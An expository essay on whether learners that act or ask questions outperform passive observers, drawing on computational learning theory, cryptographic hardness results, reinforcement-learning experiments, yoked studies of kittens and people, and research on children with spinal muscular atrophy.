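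By this measure, an observer with less computing power can have more to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules determine which cells on a grid are on or off at each step. An observer with unlimited computing power can predict any later grid by running the rules. A limited observer does better to learn about the shapes that emerge, such as gliders, small patterns that move across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the rules, but an observer can learn about them by watching.

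Finzi and colleagues also argue that the order of the data matters, although in classical information theory it doesn't change the total amount of information. An observer with unlimited computing needs about 2,000 bits to describe two 1,024-bit primes and their product, whichever comes first. An observer with limited computing needs about 1,000 more bits if the product comes first, as it does in Yudkowsky's list of factored numbers.

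That example affects only the part that looks random. Finzi and colleagues also report that some orderings lead a model to learn more structure and perform better on new kinds of task, even though its predictions during training are worse. A harder order can force the model to work out relationships it could ignore in an easier one. They cite evidence that language models learn English better when they read it forwards than backwards.

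An observer can benefit from this without acting on the world. If it has a stored record, it can read the record in any order or compute new data from it. But reordering can't supply a fact that the record doesn't determine. Finzi and colleagues also point out that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will help with a particular task. A network trained on the Game of Life might learn a great deal about gliders that it could never use for anything else.

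## Proofs that interaction can fail to help or can add difficulty

Choosing inputs helps a learner when it can use them to isolate one part of a hidden rule. For some rules this is impossible, and a learner that can choose any input does no better than one that is given random examples. Acting can also add a difficulty, because an agent may first have to work out how to reach the situations it can learn from.

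### Rules that look like coin tosses

A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to assign a label to each string. Anyone with the key can quickly compute the label of any string, but without it no efficient algorithm can tell the labels from coin tosses, even if it chooses the strings. Such functions exist if one-way functions do.

In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to label strings, from a generator that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. Suppose the generator turns 200 bits into 400. To label a string, the holder of the key stretches the key to 400 bits, then keeps the left half if the string's first bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. The holder then stretches that half and uses the string's second bit to choose again, repeating this for each remaining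 bit. The label is the first bit of the final half. Labelling a 200-bit string takes 200 rounds, although there are 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences of choices.

A reasoner with unlimited computing power needs few labels to find the key. A wrong key matches each label about half the time, so after 220 labels the chance that any wrong key still fits them all is about one in a million. The labels therefore contain enough information to determine the key, but finding it is computationally hard.

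Asking questions doesn't help a learner find this rule. Comparing two strings that differ in one bit works for parity rules, but it fails here because the strings lead to different halves at that bit, and everything afterwards looks unrelated.

Valiant's 1984 argument, which Servedio sets out, rules out every other efficient strategy too. Suppose that a learner asks as many questions as it has time for and then labels new strings correctly 60 per cent of the time. We could then tell the rule from coin tosses by checking the learner's predictions on 1,000 new random strings. About 600 would be correct if the labels came from the rule, and about 500 if they came from coin tosses, so a cut-off at 550 would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But the rule is a pseudorandom function, which no efficient algorithm can tell from coin tosses, so no such learner exists. The argument also covers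 learners with a much smaller advantage over guessing, since the test can use more strings.

These rules need not be complicated. Servedio reports that if certain products of two primes are hard to factor, pseudorandom functions can be computed by circuits only five layers deep, whose gates take a majority vote of their inputs. For fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, one method learns from uniformly random examples in slightly more than polynomial time. Michael Kharitonov showed, under a stronger assumption about factoring, that asking questions can't improve on that method by much.

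### Questions about inputs that don't matter

A rule that is hard to learn from random examples can be easier to learn by asking questions. One example is Kearns and Valiant's automata, which decrypt messages using arithmetic already included in the input.

The earlier RSA example used 10,403 as the product and 7 as the public power. Encrypting 2 gives 128, and the secret power 8,743 turns 128 back into 2. In binary, 8,743 is 10001000100111. If the input already contains 128, 128², 128⁴, 128⁸ and so on, each as a remainder after division by 10,403, decryption only multiplies the six entries that match the 1s. A learner that can ask questions can submit a false list, with 2 in one place and 1 everywhere else. The answer is 2 if the secret power uses that place, and 1 if it doesn't. Fourteen such questions reveal the whole secret power, whereas random examples never contain a false list.

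Some ciphers stay secure even if attackers can get messages of their choice decrypted, for example because the owner of the key refuses to decrypt any message that isn't properly formed. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Dana Angluin and Kharitonov showed that the decryption rules of such ciphers are hard to learn even with membership queries.

They also proved a theorem about DNF formulas that holds whether or not those formulas are hard to learn. As Servedio states it, if certain one-way functions exist, then either a polynomial-time learner can learn polynomial-size DNF formulas from random examples alone, or no polynomial-time learner can learn them even with queries. The examples may be drawn from any probability distribution.

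The proof uses digital signatures. Take any DNF formula, and suppose that the source attaches a valid signature to every string it produces. Now change the rule so that a string with an invalid signature always has label 1, while a string with a valid signature has the label that the original formula gives it. A learner has two kinds of question available:

- It can ask about a string that the source has already signed, but it has seen that label.
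- It can ask about a new string with a signature of its own making. The signature will almost certainly be invalid, so the label will be 1.

The learner could have answered all these questions itself. Anyone with a fast method that used questions could therefore sign random examples of the original formula and supply the answers themselves, which would give a fast method that needed only random examples. Similarly, feeding forged banknotes to a vending machine that rejects every forgery reveals nothing about how it treats genuine notes.

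The simple RSA signatures described earlier are too easy to forge, so the proof needs a stronger scheme. The changed rule also has to remain a DNF formula (an OR of ANDs), so each input includes a record of every step in checking its signature. The check fails if any step is wrong, and each step involves only a few bits, so "some step is wrong, or the original formula is true" can be written as an OR of ANDs.

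DNF formulas are probably hard to learn from random examples. Servedio describes a proof that no polynomial-time method can learn them once the number of ANDs grows slightly faster than log *n*. The proof assumes that it is hard to show that certain random logic puzzles have no solution. Together with Angluin and Kharitonov's theorem, this would mean that asking questions doesn't make DNF formulas tractable either. The assumption about puzzles is less secure than most. An earlier proof of the same type used a stronger version, which other researchers soon refuted.

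### When the inputs are uniformly random

The signatures make questions useless only because the source produces signed strings. If every string were equally likely, a 200-bit signature would almost never be valid, so a learner that always predicts 1 would almost always be right.

Jackson's method of combining parity rules uses queries to learn every DNF formula in polynomial time when inputs are uniformly random. It finds the useful parity rules with a search that Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour developed from a cryptographic technique.

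The advantage of a parity rule is the share of strings on which it agrees with the formula minus the share on which it disagrees. Bit 1 agrees with "(bit 1 and bit 2) or (bit 3 and not bit 4)" on 11 of 16 strings, so its advantage is 11/16 − 5/16 = 3/8. The squares of the advantages of all parity rules add up to 1, so at most 100 rules can have an advantage of 0.1 or more, positive or negative, even though 200 bits allow 2²⁰⁰ rules.

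The learner splits the rules into those that include position 1 and those that don't, and estimates the sum of the squared advantages in each group. It discards any group whose sum is below 0.01, splits each remaining group by position 2, and continues through the positions in this way. At most 100 groups can remain after each round, so the search takes at most about 40,000 estimates.

To make an estimate after 50 positions, the learner asks for the labels of pairs of strings that differ only within those 50 positions. For each pair, it compares whether the labels differ with whether the parities at the group's chosen positions differ. Two random 200-bit strings would agree on the other 150 positions about once in 10⁴⁵ attempts. An observer of a random walk can work around the lack of such pairs, but an observer of independent examples has no known way to do so in polynomial time.

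### Labels that no rule fits

The same search works when no parity rule fits all the labels. If one parity rule agrees with 60 per cent of them, its advantage is 0.2 and the learner will find it, even if an adversary chose which labels to get wrong and the errors never change. This is agnostic learning, in which the learner must predict almost as well as the best rule in a class without assuming that any rule in the class is right. Servedio notes that, for uniformly random inputs, learners with queries can also do this efficiently for decision trees, which label a string by checking single bits in a branching sequence.

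Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that if an agnostic learner has to cope with every possible source of inputs, asking for the labels of strings it chooses never lets it learn quickly what it couldn't learn quickly from random examples. Given a fast learner that asks questions, someone with only a large set of random examples can run it on those examples and answer the questions themselves. They give the known label if the string is in the set and 0 if it isn't. The invented answers don't matter, because the learner has to do almost as well on the examples as the best rule does, whatever the labels are elsewhere. If the set is large enough compared with the rule that the learner produces, that rule will also do well on new examples.

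This trick would fail in ordinary PAC learning, where the learner's guarantee holds only if some rule in the class fits all the labels. The invented zeros could contradict every rule in the class. Feldman also proved that, if one-way functions exist and inputs are uniformly random, an agnostic learner can learn some classes efficiently with queries but not without them. Whether queries help therefore depends on the class of rules, the distribution of inputs, and what the learner may assume about the labels.

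### Deeper neural networks

A learner that can ask questions can efficiently learn any neural network with one hidden layer, within the limits on weights and accuracy described earlier. No comparable method is known for two hidden layers. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proved that no polynomial-time method can learn these networks from normally distributed random inputs, even with exact outputs. The proof assumes the hardness of learning with rounding, a problem like learning with errors except that the learner gets rounded values instead of noisy ones. The paper also proved, without any assumption, that no efficient learner can succeed if it uses only approximate averages over the data, as almost all the methods with guarantees for simpler networks do.

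Chen and colleagues show that, for some fixed number of hidden layers greater than two, networks are intractable to learn even for a learner that can ask for the output at any input, if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions is true. They leave open whether queries would make networks with two hidden layers tractable. The answer depends partly on how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function, which is a long-standing open problem.

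The proof for queries turns a pseudorandom function on bits into a network on real numbers, with positive numbers counting as 1 and negative numbers as 0. Because the network's output is continuous, it must change steeply near zero instead of jumping. A learner might query inputs in this steep region, where the output would mix several labels and perhaps reveal information about the function's key.

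The construction prevents this by subtracting a penalty that is large whenever an input is on a ramp. If the result is negative, the network outputs zero. Anyone can compute the penalty without the key, so the network's output at any point reveals at most the label of one bit string. A fast way to learn the network would therefore give a fast way to learn the pseudorandom function.

### The combination lock

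A learner with membership queries can ask about any input directly, but an agent has to reach each situation through its own actions. In the simplest example, a combination lock, the agent makes *k* choices between two options on each attempt. Only one of the 2ᵏ possible sequences earns a reward, and the agent gets no other feedback on whether its choices were right.

For *k* = 40, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences. An agent that never repeats one needs about 550 billion attempts on average, and an agent that chooses at random each time needs about 1.1 trillion. As with the 30-press keypad, the combination isn't in the agent's data, so more computing power wouldn't help. An observer learns the combination by watching somebody open the lock once.

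If a light goes out at the first wrong choice, the agent needs far fewer attempts. It makes about 20 mistakes on average, each at a different position, and opens the lock on about its twenty-first attempt.

Suppose that instead of the light, the agent gets a camera image after every choice. The image contains enough information to tell whether the agent is still on the right path, but the agent doesn't know how to read it. The agent now has to solve a prediction problem to explore efficiently, and it has to explore to collect the data it needs to solve that problem.

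### Exploring without labels

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) studied block Markov decision processes in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*. These environments have a small number of hidden states, such as the rooms of a building. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent sees only a rich observation, such as an image, and each possible observation comes from only one state. The agent starts again after a fixed number of steps.

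The problem would be easy for an agent that could read the observations. An agent that can't read them at first still needs only a modest number of attempts, which grows with the size of the hidden environment and the logarithm of the number of possible ways to read an image. If there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, that logarithm is only 1,000 bits. But the running time of the known general methods grows with the number of ways itself.

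Golowich and colleagues compare two tasks in these environments. In the prediction task, a learner receives observations labelled 0 or 1, where the chance of a 1 depends only on the hidden state, and must estimate that chance for new observations. In the exploration task, the agent gets no labels and must find a set of strategies that together reach every hidden state reasonably often. For instance, if the best possible strategy reaches a certain room 85 per cent of the time, the agent's strategies might have to reach it at least 6 per cent of the time on average.

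A two-step example shows why exploration is harder. The hidden state is a random bit. The agent sees an observation and chooses 0 or 1, and the environment adds this choice to the state, counting 1 + 1 as 0. To guarantee that it ends in state 0, the agent must choose the bit that equals the current state, so it has to read the observation.

Each observation contains a random string, one extra bit, and an encrypted copy of the state. The extra bit is the parity of the string at a hidden set of positions, plus the state, plus noise. The encrypted copy ensures that the observation determines the state, but it is useless to anyone who doesn't know the hidden set.

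Suppose the extra bit is free of noise 51 per cent of the time, and a learner in the prediction task has labels that match the state 90 per cent of the time. Adding a label to the extra bit removes the state and leaves an ordinary example of parity with noise, which is correct 50.8 per cent of the time.

The exploring agent has no labels, but it can cancel out the unknown state by adding the two observations from an attempt. If the hidden positions are 1 and 3, the state is 1 and the agent chooses 0, then without noise the strings 110 and 011 both come with the extra bit 0. The strings add up to 101 and the extra bits to 0, which is the correct parity of 101. But the extra bits are very noisy, and their sum is correct only 50.02 per cent of the time. Even with unlimited computing power, the agent would need about 1,600 times as many examples as the learner with labels.

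The gap in computing time depends on a version of the conjecture that learning parity with noise is hard. If each example is correct with probability ½ + δ, a learner with unlimited computing power can find the hidden set from about *n*/δ² examples. Golowich and colleagues assume that for certain extremely small values of δ, the time required exceeds every fixed power of 1/δ. The best method they know of, from Blum and colleagues, is consistent with this assumption.

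Combining two observations turns an advantage of δ into one of about δ². Under the assumption, this step must sometimes greatly increase the time needed. If squaring δ never multiplied the time by more than some fixed power of 1/δ, a series of such steps would lead from moderate to extreme noise in a total time that was still a fixed power of 1/δ, contradicting the assumption.

In the two-step example, an agent that acts at random reaches each state half the time, which is good enough for the exploration task. The full proof therefore uses longer environments in which random actions rarely reach some states. For any power *C*, it gives a family of environments in which exploring takes longer than predicting by a factor of at least the environment's size raised to the power *C*. Size is measured by the number of states, actions and steps, and the logarithm of the number of ways to read an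 observation.

Longer attempts produce several observations whose noise is related, which can make parity easy to learn. For example, if exactly one label in every group of three is wrong, the sum of the three labels is always wrong, so reversing it gives an equation with no noise. Golowich and colleagues had to prove that the less strongly related noise in their environments allows no such shortcut.

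### When predictions don't help an agent explore

Hiding an environment's states with a pseudorandom function is a simpler way to make it hard, but this also prevents a learner with labels from predicting anything, so exploring is no harder than predicting. Golowich and colleagues use environments like this to prove that an agent needs exponential time to find a good strategy, even with a hypothetical tool that solves any prediction problem the agent gives it, unless the tool is exponentially accurate. The result covers agents that receive rewards, and assumes that sufficiently secure pseudorandom permutations exist.

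The tool is useless because the agent cannot create informative labels. In the two-step example, the second state is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the agent always chooses 0 or always chooses 1, so comparing the results of two fixed plans shows nothing about the states. The agent has to react to its observations to produce data that differ, but it can't do that usefully until it can read them.

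The combination lock with images doesn't have this problem, because the same sequence of choices always has the same result. The agent can train a predictor to tell apart the images that follow two sequences. If the predictor succeeds, one sequence is on the right path and the other isn't. The agent keeps one sequence of each kind and extends both with each possible next choice. It therefore tests only about 160 sequences over 40 steps, though it may have to repeat each one many times. Golowich and colleagues prove that exploration reduces to prediction in all block environments where actions have fixed results.

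If somebody else has already explored and left records that cover all the states well enough, an agent only has to solve prediction problems to find a good strategy. The separation therefore doesn't show that acting is worse than watching. The learner in the prediction task does better because it has labels, and an observer who watched the exploring agent would have the same unlabelled pairs of observations as the agent. But the separation does count against the idea that an agent can always avoid a hard computation by acting, since deciding how to act can require a harder computation than the prediction it was meant to avoid.

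### Going back to an earlier situation

Some agents can return to an earlier situation and try again, as a program in a simulator can. In the two-step example, this would remove the extra difficulty and leave a task about as hard as prediction. The agent could return to the same first observation many times and choose 0 each time. The hidden state would then be the same in every second observation, while the strings and the noise would be new. Each second observation would be an example of parity with noise, correct 51 per cent of the time if the state was 0 and wrong 51 per cent of the time if it was 1. The agent could try both possibilities and would never have to add two noisy bits.

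Returning also helps with the combination lock that has a light. An agent that starts over after every mistake makes about 450 choices on average before the lock opens, while one that can return to its last correct choice makes about 60. Without the light, returning to the twentieth choice helps little, because the agent can't tell whether the first twenty were right.

A robot that can't go back can use a homing sequence instead, but only if it can recognise what it observes, which is the hard part of the two-step example.

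### Whether large computational gaps are rare

The rules and environments in these proofs are artificial, and ordinary data may not contain anything like them. *On Stronger Computational Separations Between Multimodal and Unimodal Machine Learning* (Karchmer, 2024) compares learners that train on two types of data, such as images and their captions, with learners that train on only one. It argues that one kind of computational gap between them is probably rare in practice.

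It first constructs a task that is easy with both types of data and hard with either alone, even in typical cases. The proof assumes that parity with noise is hard when the share of wrong labels is 1/√*n*, or 1 per cent for strings of 10,000 bits. At that length, each example contains 10,000 random strings and one more string, made by summing about 100 of them, flipping about 1 per cent of the sum's bits at random, and then flipping one bit on purpose. The labels give the noisy parity of every string at a hidden set of positions. The second type of data gives which strings were summed and the position of the deliberate flip.

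A learner with this list adds the labels of those strings to the label of their sum. The parities cancel, and without noise the result would be 1 exactly when the position of the deliberate flip is in the hidden set. With noise, the result is right slightly more than half the time, so a majority vote over many examples shows whether each position is in the set. Without the list, the learner would have to find about 100 strings among 10,000.

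Karchmer then proves that anyone with a task of this kind could use it for key agreement, in which two people settle on a secret while an eavesdropper hears everything they send. Alice generates examples with both types of data, keeps one type and sends Bob the other. Bob tosses a coin and labels the examples with a rule of his own if it lands heads, or at random if it lands tails. Alice learns from all but one of the labelled examples and predicts the last label. If her prediction is right, she guesses heads.

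If Alice's learned rule is right 90 per cent of the time, she guesses correctly 90 per cent of the time when the coin lands heads and 50 per cent when it lands tails, or 70 per cent overall. Standard techniques turn many such rounds into a reliable shared key. The eavesdropper sees only one type of data and the labels. If these were enough to tell heads from tails, they would also be enough to learn the rule, and the task wouldn't be hard with one type of data after all.

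Cryptographers know only a few ways to achieve key agreement. From this, Karchmer infers that natural processes rarely produce data with the necessary structure, and that systems trained on several types of data succeed mostly because they need fewer examples. This is a reasonable guess, but the theorem shows only that a natural task with such a gap would also give a cipher. Useful ciphers can also rest on quite simple rules. Servedio mentions proposals for public-key encryption in which each bit of the decrypted message depends on only about log *n* bits of the input.

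The theorem covers gaps larger than any polynomial, in typical cases, for data that an efficient process can generate. Karchmer doesn't claim that smaller gaps are rare, and they can matter a great deal. A learner that needs *n* steps instead of *n*⁴ saves almost a trillion steps when *n* is 1,000.

Karchmer doesn't discuss learners that ask questions or act, so applying the argument to them is an inference. The argument seems to apply when acting only gives an agent a second type of data. Suppose a robot photographs and handles each object, and handling one object doesn't affect the next. The robot has touch data as well as images, while an observer has only the images. If the data had the form the theorem requires, a large computational gap between the robot and the observer would give a key-agreement protocol.

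The theorem doesn't carry over to learners that gain by choosing their questions. If Alice sent Bob her questions and he sent back the answers, the eavesdropper would see both and could learn exactly what Alice learned. Parity with noise, which is easy with questions and apparently hard without them, shows that the problem extends beyond this protocol. Extending the theorem to all learners with questions would give a way to build key agreement from the version of parity with noise that has a fixed share of wrong labels, which Karchmer describes as a major open question.

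If an efficient process generates the rules and the examples, a large gap between learning by asking questions and learning from random examples still implies that one-way functions exist. If they did not exist, a learner could work backwards from the examples to a rule that might have produced them. But one-way functions seem much easier to find than key agreement, so there is less reason to think such gaps are rare.

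## Experiments comparing learners that act with learners that watch

Psychologists and AI researchers have compared learners that act with learners that watch, often with a yoked design, in which one learner acts and its partner receives the data those actions produce. If both learners receive the same data and the active one still does better, missing information can't by itself explain the difference.

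Yoking also removes the advantage that the proofs about asking questions rely on. With noisy parity, for example, a yoked partner would receive the same strings and labels as the learner that asked the questions and could take the same majority votes, so the two would tie. Questions could still be useful despite the tie, because the partner would have benefited from the first learner's questions. To find out whether the choice of questions reduced the computation needed, an experimenter would need a third learner that received enough random examples to determine the answer.

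When yoked learners perform differently, the cause may be the amount of computation required, but it may also be attention, practice at controlling a body, or a quirk of the training algorithm. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) explains another problem, which the psychologist Russell Church identified. The timing of events fits the active animal's behaviour better than its partner's. Suppose two animals are each alert half the time, independently, and the active one moves only when it is alert. It is then alert for every change its movements cause, while its partner is alert for only half of them. The partner would learn less even if acting had no benefit of its own, and testing more pairs wouldn't remove the bias.

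### The kitten carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known yoked experiment. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from sessions in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked in a harness, and a mechanism carried its partner around in a small gondola, so that both saw nearly the same moving scene.

The active kittens later passed three tests. They stretched out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects, and avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over an apparent drop. The passive kittens failed all three tests but behaved normally after two days of moving freely in a lit room, so the carousel had delayed their development without lasting damage.

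In a follow-up published in 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether being carried had only made the kittens reluctant to respond to what they saw. They let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it was carried. The kittens passed the tests with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other. A general reluctance to respond can't explain this, because it would have affected both eyes.

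Kittens may need to pay attention to what they see, rather than walk, to learn to judge depth. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues carried one group of kittens past no scenery of their own choosing but gave them toy racing cars to watch, and let another group start a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the shallow side of a visual cliff from the deep side, although neither had walked through the scene. Kittens that had similar exposure to light but nothing interesting to watch did not learn this.

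Experiments on people had a similar history. Held and his colleagues found that people wearing prisms, which shift everything they see to one side, adapted when they walked but not when somebody pushed them in a wheelchair. People who steered the wheelchair themselves didn't adapt either, so control alone wasn't enough. But other researchers found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. By the late 1970s most researchers had concluded that active movement helps but isn't essential.

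The two kittens also received slightly different data. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the passive kitten had no access to the active kitten's motor commands. To place a paw on a surface it can see, a kitten has to know how its commands to its legs relate to what it sees. The active kitten could observe this relationship at every step, but the passive kitten's data hardly contained it, and unlimited computing power would not have supplied it. Because the passive kitten was missing this information, we can learn little about locked facts from the experiment. A recording from a remote-controlled robot can include the operator's commands as well as the camera images, so a system that learns from it need not lack this information.

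### People who choose their own examples

An experimenter can give identical data to people who act and people who watch. In *Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014), some people chose which examples to see, while yoked partners saw the same examples in the same order. A third group received examples that nobody had chosen. Everyone had to work out whether an antenna picks up channel 1 or channel 2. The antennas differed in size and in the angle of a line across them. Dohnke and Russwinkel (2026) have since adapted the task to test a computer model of human learning.

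Choosing helped when the rule depended on one feature, such as "large antennas pick up channel 2", but gave no clear advantage when people had to combine size and angle. If choosing helped only by making people more attentive, it should have helped with both kinds of rule.

Markant and Gureckis favour an explanation based on the ideas a learner is testing. Suppose antennas larger than 70 pick up channel 2 and all others pick up channel 1. Alice is deciding whether the cut-off is 50 or 70, so she asks about an antenna of size 60 with its line at 20 degrees. The answer is channel 1, which rules out 50. Bob, her yoked partner, is deciding between "size above 70" and "angle above 45 degrees". This antenna would pick up channel 1 under both of his rules, so the answer doesn't help him choose.

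This is closer than the kitten experiment to the argument from computational hardness. If Alice and Bob could each keep every possible rule in mind, they would gain the same information from the example. Bob falls behind because he considers only a few rules at a time and the example tests someone else's rules. The explanation also fits the finding that choosing examples gave no advantage when the real rule combined two features. People who mostly test one-feature rules will choose examples that suit those rules, and these may help little in finding a combined rule.

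The saving is small, however. With 100 possible cut-offs for each feature, there are only 200 rules of the kind Alice and Bob are considering, and a computer could check them all against every example. Bob also needs examples that fit his current ideas, but a teacher who knew what he was thinking could choose them for him.

MacDonald and Frank replicated the advantage for active learners in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?* (2016). David Sobel and Tamar Kushnir reported in 2006 that people worked out causes better from data they had generated themselves than from data others had generated. But in a 2012 review of the field, *Self-Directed Learning*, Gureckis and Markant wrote that the reasons for such advantages, and their limits, were still poorly understood. People may also remember material better when they have chosen it, which has nothing to do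 with how hard an inference is.

### A game-playing network that learned from another's games

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) modelled their experiment on the kitten carousel. They used a type of neural network from the mid-2010s that learns to play Atari video games. The network estimates the future score that each available move would lead to. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes moves at random.

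An active network learned from games it played. A passive network, with the same design but different random starting values, trained on the same data in the same order. Unlike the passive kitten, the passive network had a record of every move.

The passive network generally failed to learn to play well. Ostrovski and colleagues plot both networks' learning curves for each of 57 games and the median score across them, but don't give a figure for the gap. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different moves in more than 75 per cent of situations, on average across the games. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some moves, and these errors grew during training.

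Suppose in some situation moving left is worth 10 points and moving right is worth 4. The active network nearly always moves left, so the data contain very little about moving right. The passive network must estimate the value of moving right from similar situations, and its estimate is 12. When it plays, it moves right and reaches a situation the data hardly cover, where its next estimate may be even worse. The active network can make the same mistake, but it then moves right, scores 4 and corrects its estimate.

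Ostrovski and colleagues tested several explanations by changing one part of the experiment at a time:

| Change | Effect on the passive network |
|---|---|
| It learns from the active network's estimates of future scores instead of its own | It stops overestimating, but the gap shrinks only slightly |
| The active network makes more random moves | It does much better relative to the active network |
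| It can train on a larger store of past moves | Its decline is mostly slower, but not prevented |
| It trains for longer on the same data | It does worse |
| Both networks have wider layers | The gap tends to shrink |
| Both networks have more layers | The gap tends to grow |
| It shares all but the last layer with the active network | It plays as well as the active network |
| 10 to 20 per cent of its data come from its own play | The gap shrinks substantially |
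| Half of its data come from its own play | The gap disappears |

They concluded that the main problem was how a flexible network fills gaps in a fixed dataset. Learning from its own estimates made the errors larger but didn't cause them.

One of their tests began with two identical networks that already played well. One stopped learning but kept playing, and the other trained on the data this produced. In all but the easiest games, the second network's play quickly collapsed, even though its data came from a copy of the network it started as. It learned to predict scores accurately for the moves in the data, but its estimates for other moves drifted. In a variant of the test, a passive network that started from scratch also learned to predict the scores but never played better than chance.

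The passive network did worse mostly because the results it needed were too rare in its data and its training method handled that shortage badly. The experiment doesn't show that the network faced a hard computation. If it had only needed more computing, longer training on the same data should have helped, but it made things worse. The data also contained the active network's moves, so a learner that copied the usual move in each situation would have avoided many of the errors. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network to reproduce the active network's estimates for every move, the difference in performance became much smaller, and it disappeared in some games. They also note that other researchers had trained networks successfully on recorded games, and suggest that those networks did better because they had 200 million recorded steps instead of one million.

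### Later replications and remedies

*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) later reported the same problem in groups of agents that pooled their data. Individual agents could perform much worse than an agent trained alone, which the researchers attribute to how little of the shared data each agent had produced. A method that improved the agents' internal representations reduced this gap, so part of the problem came from how the agents learned.

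*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with DreamerV3, a newer system that learns a model of its environment and trains inside it. The 31 tasks included simulated walking, handling objects and simple games. One passive agent received the active agent's training data in the original order, and another could use the full record from the start. Both usually did worse than the active agent.

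In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. Its final route ran through places that typically appeared 650 times in its training data, compared with 54.5 and 37 times for the two passive agents. The passive agents' models of the maze contained errors, which the agents learned to exploit by practising inside those models. They then wandered into places their data barely covered and got stuck. Giving a passive agent the active agent's model reduced the problem in some tasks but left a large gap in others.

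Passive agents did even worse when trained on recordings of expert play, because the recordings rarely show what happens after a mistake. They did much better with data from an agent that explored by looking for situations where several versions of its model disagreed, which led it to visit far more of the environment. Passive agents trained on these data generally did better than the explorer itself, and in some tasks they matched an active agent trained for the task. On harder tasks, pure exploration produced too much irrelevant data, and a mixture of exploration and practice at the task worked better.

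The passive agents' success with exploration data counts against the view that each agent must act for itself, although some agent had to explore to produce the data.

A little experience of its own also helped a passive agent, which could match the active agent's performance when 10 per cent of its data came from its own actions. Chen and colleagues then let the agent collect more of its own data only when its model made unusually large errors, which reduced the average share to 5.67 per cent across the 31 tasks. This figure excludes the test runs used to detect those errors, which were four episodes every 5,000 steps. In *Space Invaders*, the passive agent could solve the task without any data of its own, and it learned faster than the active one.

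Schulz's experiment with language models removes one weakness of yoking, because the two learners start as identical copies. Each copy of a small model played a text game in which it answered A or B twice. In each pair, one copy usually earned a reward when it answered B and then A. Its partner received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new task. The expected reward of the copies whose rewards had depended on their answers rose by 4.02 percentage points more than that of their partners, and they did better in all eight pairs.

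However, the two copies had practised different answers during the first game, so in another experiment Schulz wrote the answers in advance and trained both copies on them. One copy received rewards after one particular sequence of answers, while the other received rewards unrelated to its answers. The first copy again learned a new task faster. Schulz calls this an effect of control, but neither copy chose its answers here. Their data differed in whether a pattern linked answers to rewards, and a learner that only watched could receive that pattern too.

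### Children who can move very little

Spinal muscular atrophy provides a natural experiment on a much broader kind of intelligence. Children with this genetic disease have too little of a protein called SMN, and the nerve cells that control their muscles die. According to *Executive function is inversely correlated with physical function*, a study of adults with the disease, type I begins in the first six months of life, and most children with it have died in infancy. Children with type II become ill before 18 months and learn to sit but never to walk. Children with type III learn to walk. New treatments are changing how the disease progresses.

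If children had to move through the world to become intelligent, those who never walked should do badly on intelligence tests. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues gave such tests to 96 young patients, of whom 18 had type I, 58 had type II and 20 had type III. For comparison, they also tested 45 unaffected siblings and 59 healthy children from other families. The patients had normal intelligence, with no differences between the types, and the adolescent patients scored higher than the healthy adolescents.

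The systematic review *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* notes that the sample was not typical of the most severe cases. Of 261 patients, 128 had died, mostly those with type I, and some of the surviving type I patients were close to type II. The result is therefore much better supported for children who can sit but not walk than for those who can hardly move.

Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy*, reviewed 23 studies, including several of children with type I who had survived because of the new treatments. Results from some of these studies show how much the picture varies:

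| Children tested | Intelligence or language |
|---|---|
| 57 with type II or III, average age 9 | 72 per cent had a normal IQ, 11 per cent were above average, 14 per cent were borderline and 3 per cent had a mild intellectual disability |
| 16 with types I to III, aged 2 to 15 | Average IQ was 102, but 73 per cent had a spoken-language disorder |
| 20 with type I, average age 3 | 11 scored below 85, including nine at 70 or below; three scored above 115 |
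| 41 with type I, median age just under 3 | The median score was 85, with a range from 55 to 120 |
| 37 with type I, aged 4 to 9 | Most learned to speak, though often below the usual level for their age |
| 24 infants and toddlers, 14 treated after symptoms appeared and 10 before | Those treated late had small vocabularies for their age; those treated early communicated normally |

Children with type I have more difficulties on average. Their limited movement may be one reason, since a child who can't reach for things has fewer chances to explore. But the shortage of SMN protein may also affect the brain directly, and *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1*, a review with two case reports, says the cause of the lower scores is unclear. Early treatment can't separate the two explanations, because it both raises SMN levels and improves movement.

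The tests are also a problem because many require a child to point, handle objects or speak, so a weak child can score badly without reasoning badly. In one study that Gnazzo and colleagues include, 12 children with type I could answer matching puzzles by looking at a screen, but they still got fewer right and took longer than healthy children. Weak hands are therefore less likely to explain the whole difference, but the study doesn't separate the effects of limited exploration from the disease's effects on the brain.

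These problems make the low scores hard to interpret, but they don't account for the high ones. Many children with type II have reached normal intelligence without ever walking, so walking isn't necessary for it. The three children with type I who scored above 115 suggest that even severe weakness in early life doesn't rule out high intelligence. But three toddlers are not much evidence, and treatment may have let them move more than their diagnosis implies.

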